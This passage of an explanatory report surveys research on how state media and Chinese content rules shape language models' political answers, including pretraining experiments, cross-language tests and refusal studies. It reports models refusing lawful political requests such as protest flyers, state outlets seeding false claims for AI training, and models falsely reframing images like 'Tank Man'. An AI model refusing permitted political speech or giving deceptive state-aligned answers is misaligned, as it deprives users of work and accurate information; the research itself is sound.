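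All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference, since the unscripted articles covered similar topics in the same years. The study included no Chinese text free of state influence. The general web pages came largely from a censored internet, and their slant may come partly from ordinary national pride and partly from censorship.

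The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the same text on a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the state articles last, and later text tends to have a stronger effect. They advise caution about the result for that reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority.

When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank but did not disappear. A developer that puts more work into Chinese post-training might therefore weaken the slant from pretraining. The main result held when the team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. The slant also carried over into other languages, most strongly traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

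### The same question in two languages

The researchers could not retrain ChatGPT or Claude, but they could compare the models' answers in different languages. If state text affects a model mainly in the language the text is written in, a commercial model's answers should be more favorable to China in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. They saw each pair of answers in a single language, so they did not know which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favorable one 75.3% of the time for 70 prompts about China, and 52.8% of the time, or about chance, for 191 prompts about other countries and their leaders.

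The average for the control prompts, which were about other countries, hides a rough split into two groups. The Chinese version was kinder in one and harsher in the other. A larger test, with AI judges and 828 prompts on six countries, helps to explain this. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Chinese state media are friendlier to Russia and North Korea than the English-language press is, so the exceptions fit the theory reasonably well.

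On China itself, the gap was wider in the more capable model of each pair. The answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For OpenAI's models, it won 72.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with GPT-4o.

The team then replaced its own prompts with 952 real ones that mention Xi or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. Nearly half of those are requests to write something, such as a school essay, so some of the slant may reach people who don't use chatbots.

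### Thirty-seven countries

If press control works this way in China, it should work elsewhere too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. This excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which many governments' media mix. They put about 134 prompts per country to four models, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

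The less free a country's press, the more often the model's answers were more favorable to the government in the local language. In the freest countries, Claude's answers hardly differed between the two languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the local one.

To test whether some languages simply produce more flattering answers about any country, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of the less free countries than in English. The main pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

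This is still a correlation. Countries without a free press also tend to differ from other countries in wealth and in how much text is online in their languages. Post-training may also lead models to infer from the language who is asking and give an answer that such a person would like, which could produce a similar pattern even without state articles in the training data.

The researchers accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their conclusion on all six studies together. Their collection of state-coordinated text is incomplete, so the 1.64% figure is probably too low. None of their experiments shows how a commercial model would answer if it had never seen such text. The evidence is strong for China, where they traced official wording from newspapers into training data and then into models' output. They did not trace wording this way for the other 37 countries,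 but found the pattern one would expect if the same thing had happened there.

### The rerun on 2026 models

Review took almost a year and a half, and the paper's models were obsolete by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports that every model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, the co-author who built the site, puts the correlation between press freedom and more favorable local-language answers at −0.89 across 38 countries, now including China.

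The new percentages are not strictly comparable with the old ones. A panel of AI judges replaced the single judge for most models, and the team dropped any prompt that a model refused in either language. Dropping these prompts removed 23.8% of those about the six countries in the Chinese-English test for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original studies usually kept such refusals, which then lost the comparison.

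The language gap also doesn't measure slant that a model shows in both languages. For example, the gap is small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro because its English answers already favor Beijing.

Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases from memory. That is plausible, since larger models memorize more, but changes in the test may account for some of the increase. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, explains that the new scoring looks for the best match anywhere in the output, while the old scoring checked only the beginning. The newer models could also write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, which left more room for a match. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment.

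### Open text carried the influence

Tran's brief predicts that a model trained on one country's approved data will repeat that country's outlook. The models in these studies were mostly American and trained on text from much of the world, yet the same model still described governments more favorably in languages whose media those governments control. Someone in Hanoi asking ChatGPT a question in Vietnamese and someone in Chicago asking it in English can get different pictures of Vietnam's government, even though Vietnam did not build the model and no localization law required them to use different ones.

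The premise about training data holds up fairly well. A small amount of text changed Llama's answers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's post-training did not close the gap between languages. But localization played no part in this. A government that scripts the news wants people to read it and has no reason to keep it inside the country. If China had prevented foreign crawlers from copying its official press, American models would probably be less favorable to Beijing when they answer in Chinese.

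It isn't clear how much of this is deliberate. The researchers wrote in Good Authority that they had no evidence of governments trying to influence models in the past, though they expect it in future. But *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who says state-backed outlets already publish false claims largely to get them into AI models.

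A government's limits on speech can also affect foreign models without slanted news. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, nearly all American, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize targets in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi and wrote all five against Donald Trump.

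When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in most cases. This looks more like misplaced legal caution than an effect of state news. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so such refusals are avoidable.

### If independent text becomes harder to get

Restrictions on data could make state influence stronger if they removed independent text and left state text in place. Nobody has run that experiment, so the size of the effect is a matter of inference. The arithmetic of the training mix is simple, at least. Let $s$ be the share of documents on a subject that carry state-coordinated wording, and suppose developers lose access to a fraction $b$ of all the others. The new share is

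$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-b)}.$$

For Chinese pages about Central Committee plenums, the share $s$ is about 24%. If half of the other pages disappeared, it would rise to 39% without the state publishing anything new. Across all Chinese text, it would rise only from 1.64% to 3.2%, so the change would matter mostly for politics.

News publishers have already begun to restrict AI crawlers, many of them through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should leave alone. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so. The consultancy FT Strategies examined 70 large publishers and found that 66 restricted some AI crawler at least partly.

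Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, perhaps because they escaped the financial pressure that has weakened the press in democracies. Open pages also have an advantage after training. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) observed that chatbots searching the web frequently send users to state media because leading Western outlets are behind paywalls.

Law could add to the imbalance. Independent newspapers object to scraping far more often than propaganda outlets are likely to, so a developer that followed European regulators' draft advice to leave out objecting sites would lose more independent newspapers than propaganda outlets. A transfer rule that covered public text would have a similar effect if democracies enforced it and authoritarian governments exempted their own press. That effect is hypothetical for now because existing transfer rules barely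 affect foreign crawlers.

Several things could keep the effect small. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, archives from before the bans still exist, and some AI companies pay publishers for their articles. Developers can also give independent sources more weight in training. The size of any change in models' answers is also uncertain, because the Llama experiment added state text but did not remove independent text.

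The risk is probably greatest in small languages. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that few other countries use and that is scarce in training data. Turkmen fits that description. If a few exile outlets supply most of the critical reporting in Turkmen and they block AI crawlers, a model's Turkmen training data could contain little besides the government's version of events.

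## Chinese content rules and the political answers of Chinese models

Chinese models answer political questions differently from American ones, but the difference is hard to attribute to any one policy. Chinese developers face strict data localization, a firewall that blocks much of the foreign web, and detailed rules on what AI may learn from and produce. This overlap weakens what looks like the best evidence that national data rules produce national models. The content rules are the most obvious explanation, because they explicitly require something close to what researchers observe.

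### The standard for training data and answers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the technical detail and took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

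The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of individual rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for services such as medicine. The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy" content mainly as content with any of the first 29 risks.

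Developers must sample every source of training data before and after collecting from it. They cannot use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal and unhealthy. A source can be one website, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, so the result can depend on how the developer defines it. A human-rights group's website that covers China would probably fail, but a huge web crawl containing the same pages could pass because they would be a tiny share of it. Developers must then filter everything they keep, and at least 96% of a hand-checked sample must be clean.

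Under the standard, developers who need foreign data should use it "reasonably combined" with domestic data, but there is no set ratio. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A training set with no foreign data would pass, while one with only foreign data presumably would not. The rule can therefore push a model's training mix toward domestic text, which a localization law doesn't do. The standard's training-data rules don't require developers to keep the data in China.

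At least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. Developers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and testers draw at least 1,000 of them. The test covers what the model itself produces, before any later processing, so a filter on the company's app is not enough to pass. The test is fairly lenient on politics. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 in all. If a company included only that minimum, its model could give forbidden answers to about half of those 400 and still score 90%, as long as it made no other mistakes.

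The refusal test uses two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the first set, which contains questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content. It must refuse no more than 5% of the second set, which contains questions it should answer, including some about China's system, image, history and heroic martyrs. A model that never discusses Chinese politics would therefore fail. One that discusses it in a way that harms the national image could fail the 90% test, so the surest way to pass both tests is to answer favorably.

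### Registration and enforcement

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. Its force comes mostly from its use in registration. The Interim Measures require any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening to the public. The standard's introduction lists this registration as one of the standard's uses. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

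Officials also intervene after registration. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

It is less certain how strictly anyone checks the training data. In a note to the standard's English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Companies also have some control over the tests their models must pass. CEIAS thinks they most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so an overcautious model could pass if those questions are easy.

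The rules on answers are probably easier to enforce than the rules on training data, because an official can type questions into a chatbot but needs the company's cooperation to inspect trillions of words of text.

### Refusals in nine models

Pan and Xu, whose study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

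- BaiChuan: 60%
- DeepSeek: about 36%
- Ernie Bot, from Baidu: 32%
- ChatGLM: 10%
- the five American models (three GPT and two Llama 2 versions): 0% to 2.8%

DeepSeek and GPT-4o were the only models from 2025. The others dated from 2023, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and about 8% for the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That error could be deliberate suppression, or the model may have had almost no training data about Liu and made something up.

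Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu think training text can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models, because if censored Chinese text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the refusals, and it didn't. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a Chinese developer may also filter its English text.

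Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious about everything. It is weaker evidence against censored training text as a cause, because censorship removes text on the sensitive subjects where the gap was larger.

ChatGLM is an exception because the tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. Its low refusal rate fits the idea that regulation made later models more cautious. But it is only one model, and its university origins may also explain its openness.

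### The same request in another country

A study from September 2026 gets around some of these problems by changing one detail at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. All concerned lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition or researching a policy. Each came in three versions, making 216 prompts in all, and the versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

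| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the location to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels.

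General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. Part of it is not specific to Chinese developers, though, since American models were also more reluctant about China. Subtracting the American gap from the Chinese one leaves

$$(86.1 - 24.0) - (22.9 - 0.0) = 39.2$$

percentage points. That is still a very large effect.

Chinese models also refused more requests to organise other people (59.7%) than requests that only expressed or researched a view (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. For community events with no political content, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models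 restricted criticism more than those censors did, however, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

In a broader comparison, Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. It was 18.4 points larger, but with only eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Claims that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general therefore depend on which American models are used for comparison.

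When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank to about 20 points, partly because models more often deflected instead of refusing. They changed the subject or gave heavily qualified help, which a count of explicit refusals would miss, in 23% of Chinese answers, compared with 2% of English ones.

Chinese models sometimes use Chinese official language even when asked about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party positions in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question was about. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to the Party's leadership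 of China.

Language had a large effect on slant. Across the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese official content rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, and for GLM-5 it rose from 8% to 62%. Pan and Xu's finding that origin matters more than language seems to hold for refusals but may not hold for slant.

The CEIAS test was fairly rough. Each model answered each question once per language, and Claude scored the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes them on to different hosts, some of which may add their own instructions.

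### Taiwan and political images

Questions about Taiwan produce the most uniform answers. In CEIAS's English test, official Chinese framing dominated 97.5% of Qwen's answers about Taiwan, 90% of DeepSeek's, 87.5% of Kimi's and 50% of GLM's. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the scores measure agreement with a contested political position as well as accuracy. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored ten in both.

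The models in between don't rank strictly by country. MiniMax M2, from China, scored five in Chinese and six in English. Mistral Large 3, from France, did worse, scoring four in Chinese and three in English.

Ko's most striking claim is that Chinese developers deliberately tune their models to spread propaganda in English. It rests largely on DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko reports this as statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was the only significant language gap. But the test Ko used is an approximation that works poorly for so few questions. Only four answers differed between the languages, all in the same direction, and an exact test gives

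$$p = 2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125.$$

The evidence for an English-language propaganda strategy is weak. CEIAS, which asked far more questions, found the opposite pattern for three of its four models.

A model asked about a photograph can describe it falsely instead of refusing to answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese open-weight models on 200 politically sensitive or related images, and on some of the same subjects in text alone. The study looked for "state-aligned framing", such as describing the 1989 "Tank Man" photograph, in which a man stands in front of a column of tanks in Beijing, as a military parade. Across all the tests, this framing appeared in 12.9% of answers from the Chinese models and 4.0% of answers from the others.

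The prompt's language mattered about as much as the model's origin. State-aligned framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model. The difference by origin is less certain. It was not statistically significant in a comparison of whole models, which is unsurprising because one group had only two models. The ratio between Chinese and non-Chinese models was also 3.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge but 1.6 with GPT-5.5.

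Chinese models may be shifting from refusing political questions to answering them with state-aligned framing. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, such framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% in the oldest model to 4.6% in the newest. Researchers who tracked only refusals would miss the rise in state-aligned framing and conclude that Qwen had become more open. Regulation may not be the cause, since the newer models were also somewhat larger and the last had a different architecture. But one would expect this change under a standard that penalises both unwanted refusals and unwanted political content.

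### What a developer's nationality bundles together

All these studies sort models by the country of their developer, and that country determines many things at once. A company in Beijing has to follow content rules. It also trains on a heavily censored domestic web, stores some of its data under localization law, makes its own design choices and sells to Chinese customers. If the effects simply add up, the gap between Chinese and American models is

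$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{content rules}} + \Delta_{\text{censored text}} + \Delta_{\text{localization}} + \Delta_{\text{design}} + \Delta_{\text{market}},$$

and a comparison by origin measures only the total. Testing more Chinese models doesn't help, because each comes with the same bundle.

Changing the country in a request, or comparing sensitive with harmless questions, rules out differences in skill and general caution as explanations. But content rules, censored text and a company's wish to stay on good terms with officials would all make a model treat Chinese politics differently. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals. A better test would compare the version of a pretrained model that a company prepared for registration in China with the version of the same model that it prepared for customers abroad.

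The effect of localization is even harder to isolate, because China's main localization law predates all of these chatbots. Keeping Chinese records in China should also leave American models knowing less about Chinese hospitals or payment habits, but it gives a Chinese developer no reason to make its model refuse questions about Tiananmen. Filtering of the foreign web is a somewhat better explanation, since it could deprive developers of uncensored text, but then their models should not know the censored facts.

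### Post-training or missing text

Chinese models often know the facts about censored subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models frequently gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which would be very unlikely if filtering had removed every trace of those subjects from the pretraining text. This doesn't rule out gaps in the models' knowledge of more obscure subjects, on which they may never give a correct answer.

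Comparing models before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to politically sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such exception. The result suggests that post-training introduced the sensitivity, though it can't show that anyone intended it.

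DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models allow a similar comparison because they share a pretrained base. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that V3 censored about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Selecting the prompts this way exaggerates the difference, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by pretraining text that both models share.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite R1's answers in the official app. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. R1's answers stood out from the group's, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, neither version stood out. Hosting clearly matters but is unlikely to be the whole explanation,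 because R1dacted found censorship in R1 even when it ran without DeepSeek's servers. A US government test of DeepSeek also reported Communist Party narratives in its models' answers.

There is also evidence that pretraining text affects models' political answers. Waight and colleagues showed that state media can shift the answers of American models, which never go through Chinese post-training. In the image study, the two non-Chinese models also gave state-aligned answers more often in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%). Casademunt and colleagues observed that a Llama model DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself. This may be because Llama's original pretraining was uncensored, or because the retraining examples contained little politics.

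Post-training and filters probably account for most of the refusals. Slanted answers that look cooperative are more likely to come from both the training data and these later steps, and the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes. China's content rules affect both, through the 5% limit on sources and the tests of answers.

### American models that refuse to criticise foreign leaders

Refusals that follow a foreign government's preferences also occur where no localization or content law demands them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, based on tests in March 2026, asked models for protest flyers and satirical poems about authorities in ten countries and territories. Leaving out the two DeepSeek models barely changes the averages given earlier: the other eight refused about 34% of requests about places with restrictive speech laws and 16% of those about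 freer ones. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

The researchers sent their requests in English, mostly to servers in the United States, and turned off the cloud companies' optional filters. Llama 4 Maverick wrote flyers against Donald Trump and Turkey's president but refused all five requests for one against Xi Jinping. One refusal included a statement that such material could be illegal in China. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show what caused its answer.

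Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which doesn't fit an explanation based on speech laws. Its refusal rates were highest in Anthropic's models. Perhaps the models associate Taiwan with controversy in general.

The Board could not determine what caused the differences. It suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of them and that post-training may explain the more consistent ones. When Osmonbekov asked the companies, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

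Other studies disagree about how general the pattern is. Liu and colleagues also found American models more reluctant about China. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), however, reports that Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 both refused political prompts with almost no harmful intent, but that refusal rates did not vary with the country involved.

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 refused almost equally often, but their opinions were quite different. When the Oversight Board asked for a yes or no, both DeepSeek models always answered that people should not protest against the Chinese authorities, and were generally favorable to China's leaders. But R1 was favorable to Turkey's leaders only 2% of the time. Llama also advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, but whenever it answered whether people should support those governments, it said no.

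## Whether national origin changes a model's moral and cultural values

Political censorship covers a narrow set of subjects. People also ask chatbots whether to leave a marriage or defy a parent, and a government might want a model to answer as its citizens would. A developer's nationality clearly affects how models describe politicians but has very little effect on their answers about personal morality. On those questions, both Chinese and American models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

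### Comparing a model with a country

In one part of the World Values Survey, people rate how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers ask a model the same questions, often many times each, and measure how far its average answers are from each country's. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Divorce | Taking a bribe | Parents hitting children |
|---|---|---|---|
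| Country A | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Country B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Model | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The model's average distance from country A is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 points, and from country B it is (5 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3.33 points, so the model is closer to A.

Some people give high ratings to everything, which distorts this distance. Researchers can correct for it by subtracting each row's own average (4 in all three rows here) and comparing the patterns that remain. The cosine formula that Waight and colleagues used to compare texts also works here, though it can now range from −1 to 1:

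$$\cos(\text{model}, A) = \frac{30}{\sqrt{38}\,\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.99, \qquad \cos(\text{model}, B) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{38}\,\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.11.$$

If the model had rated every action one point higher, its distance from A would have grown to 1.0, but the cosines would have stayed the same.

A model's closeness to one country is not evidence that its origin matters, since models from everywhere might be close to that country. The test is whether Chinese models lean toward Chinese people more than American models do. If $S(m,p)$ is the average similarity between models from country $m$ and people from country $p$, the origin effect is

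$$O = [S(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - S(\text{CN},\text{US})] - [S(\text{US},\text{CN}) - S(\text{US},\text{US})].$$

### Chinese models that answer like Americans

In the largest test of this kind, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 questions from the World Values Survey and the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They ran each questionnaire 20 times per model and condition, then compared the averages with the answers of thousands of Chinese and American people.

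Both American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher on average than similarity to Chinese people. The gap was about 0.315 in American models and 0.285 in Chinese ones, so the origin effect $O$ was only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, there was no detectable origin effect.

A few subjects account for much of the models' lean toward American answers. Models and Americans both rated statements about care for others much higher than Chinese participants did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On average, Chinese models gave slightly more accepting answers about homosexuality than American models did.

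Haslett and colleagues also asked the questions in both languages and told the models that they were Chinese or American. The table shows how much closer a model's answers were to those of a country's people when each factor matched that country.

| Matching factor | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Model's country of origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Language of the question | 0.017 | 0.042 |
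| Nationality assigned to the model | 0.014 | 0.038 |

All of these shifts are small, but a one-line instruction about nationality did more than the developer's country.

Some of the models' overall lean toward American answers comes from the human data. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, which suggests that Americans' answers are easier to match. This can't explain the whole lean, because all 20 models leaned further toward the Americans than the Chinese average did. It should also affect Chinese and American models about equally, so it matters less for the origin effect.

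A more serious limit is that the researchers left out parts of the survey that lacked Chinese responses. These included questions about political regimes and security, where one would most expect Chinese models to differ. Five models also refused some World Values Survey items every time, so the main analysis of that survey excludes them.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reached a similar result with a different questionnaire, based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Most of the eight models favored American values by default. The models had trouble matching Chinese values even when told to answer as a Chinese person would, although two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

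### Two studies that found national values

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models to agree or disagree with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored the answers on Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

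The main chart uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. This guarantees a contrast between the groups, but not one in the expected direction. When every relevant statement is included, the difference nearly disappears on some dimensions. On power distance, scored from −2 to 2, the American models averaged −0.31 and the Chinese models −0.24, while the two American models differed from each other by 0.42. DeepSeek R1 accepted hierarchy less than GPT-4.1 did. Qwen fits the expected Chinese pattern well, but one model is weak evidence of a national pattern.

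*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger contrast, scoring GPT-4 at 1.21 for individualism and Baidu's ERNIE Bot at −0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2. It also reported that each model closely matched its home country's Hofstede scores.

The study's methods are too weak to support this claim. It compared one model per country and asked each of its 200 questions only once, at a setting that makes answers vary. The methods section gives ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples of Chinese models, so it is unclear which one the study used. It also doesn't explain how the answers were scored. The equation for the index of similarity to each country is missing from the paper. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) would at most show that two models differ, which is little evidence of a difference between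 two countries.

### Descriptions of political figures

Origin has a clearer effect when researchers ask models to describe political figures. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations for *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They asked each model to describe a person, without hinting that the test was about opinion, and then asked the same model in a new conversation to rate how positive the description was. In an example from the 2024 preprint, Claude rated its own description of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret American surveillance files, as neutral.

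The researchers labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label. The main axis of disagreement ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the nationalist end. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, as was Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, when asked in French or Spanish. Russian models gave comparatively favourable ratings to figures associated with anti-imperialism and nationalisation.

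The most predictable result came from comparing Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models treated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. The figures the Chinese models treated more favorably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

That comparison changes the language and the developer's country together. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the researchers tested each model only in languages it officially supports. The Russian models answered in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages. Some of the difference between regions may therefore come from language. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, and they did not try to identify causes.

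Models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favorable than other American models to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was, possibly because Baidu sells mainly to Chinese customers.

These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues. China's content rules give a developer much stronger reasons to control what a model says about Xi Jinping than what it says about divorce. State media and censorship also shape the available text about political figures. A model can thus repeat Beijing's view of a Hong Kong politician and still give a typically American answer about casual sex.

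### The language of the question

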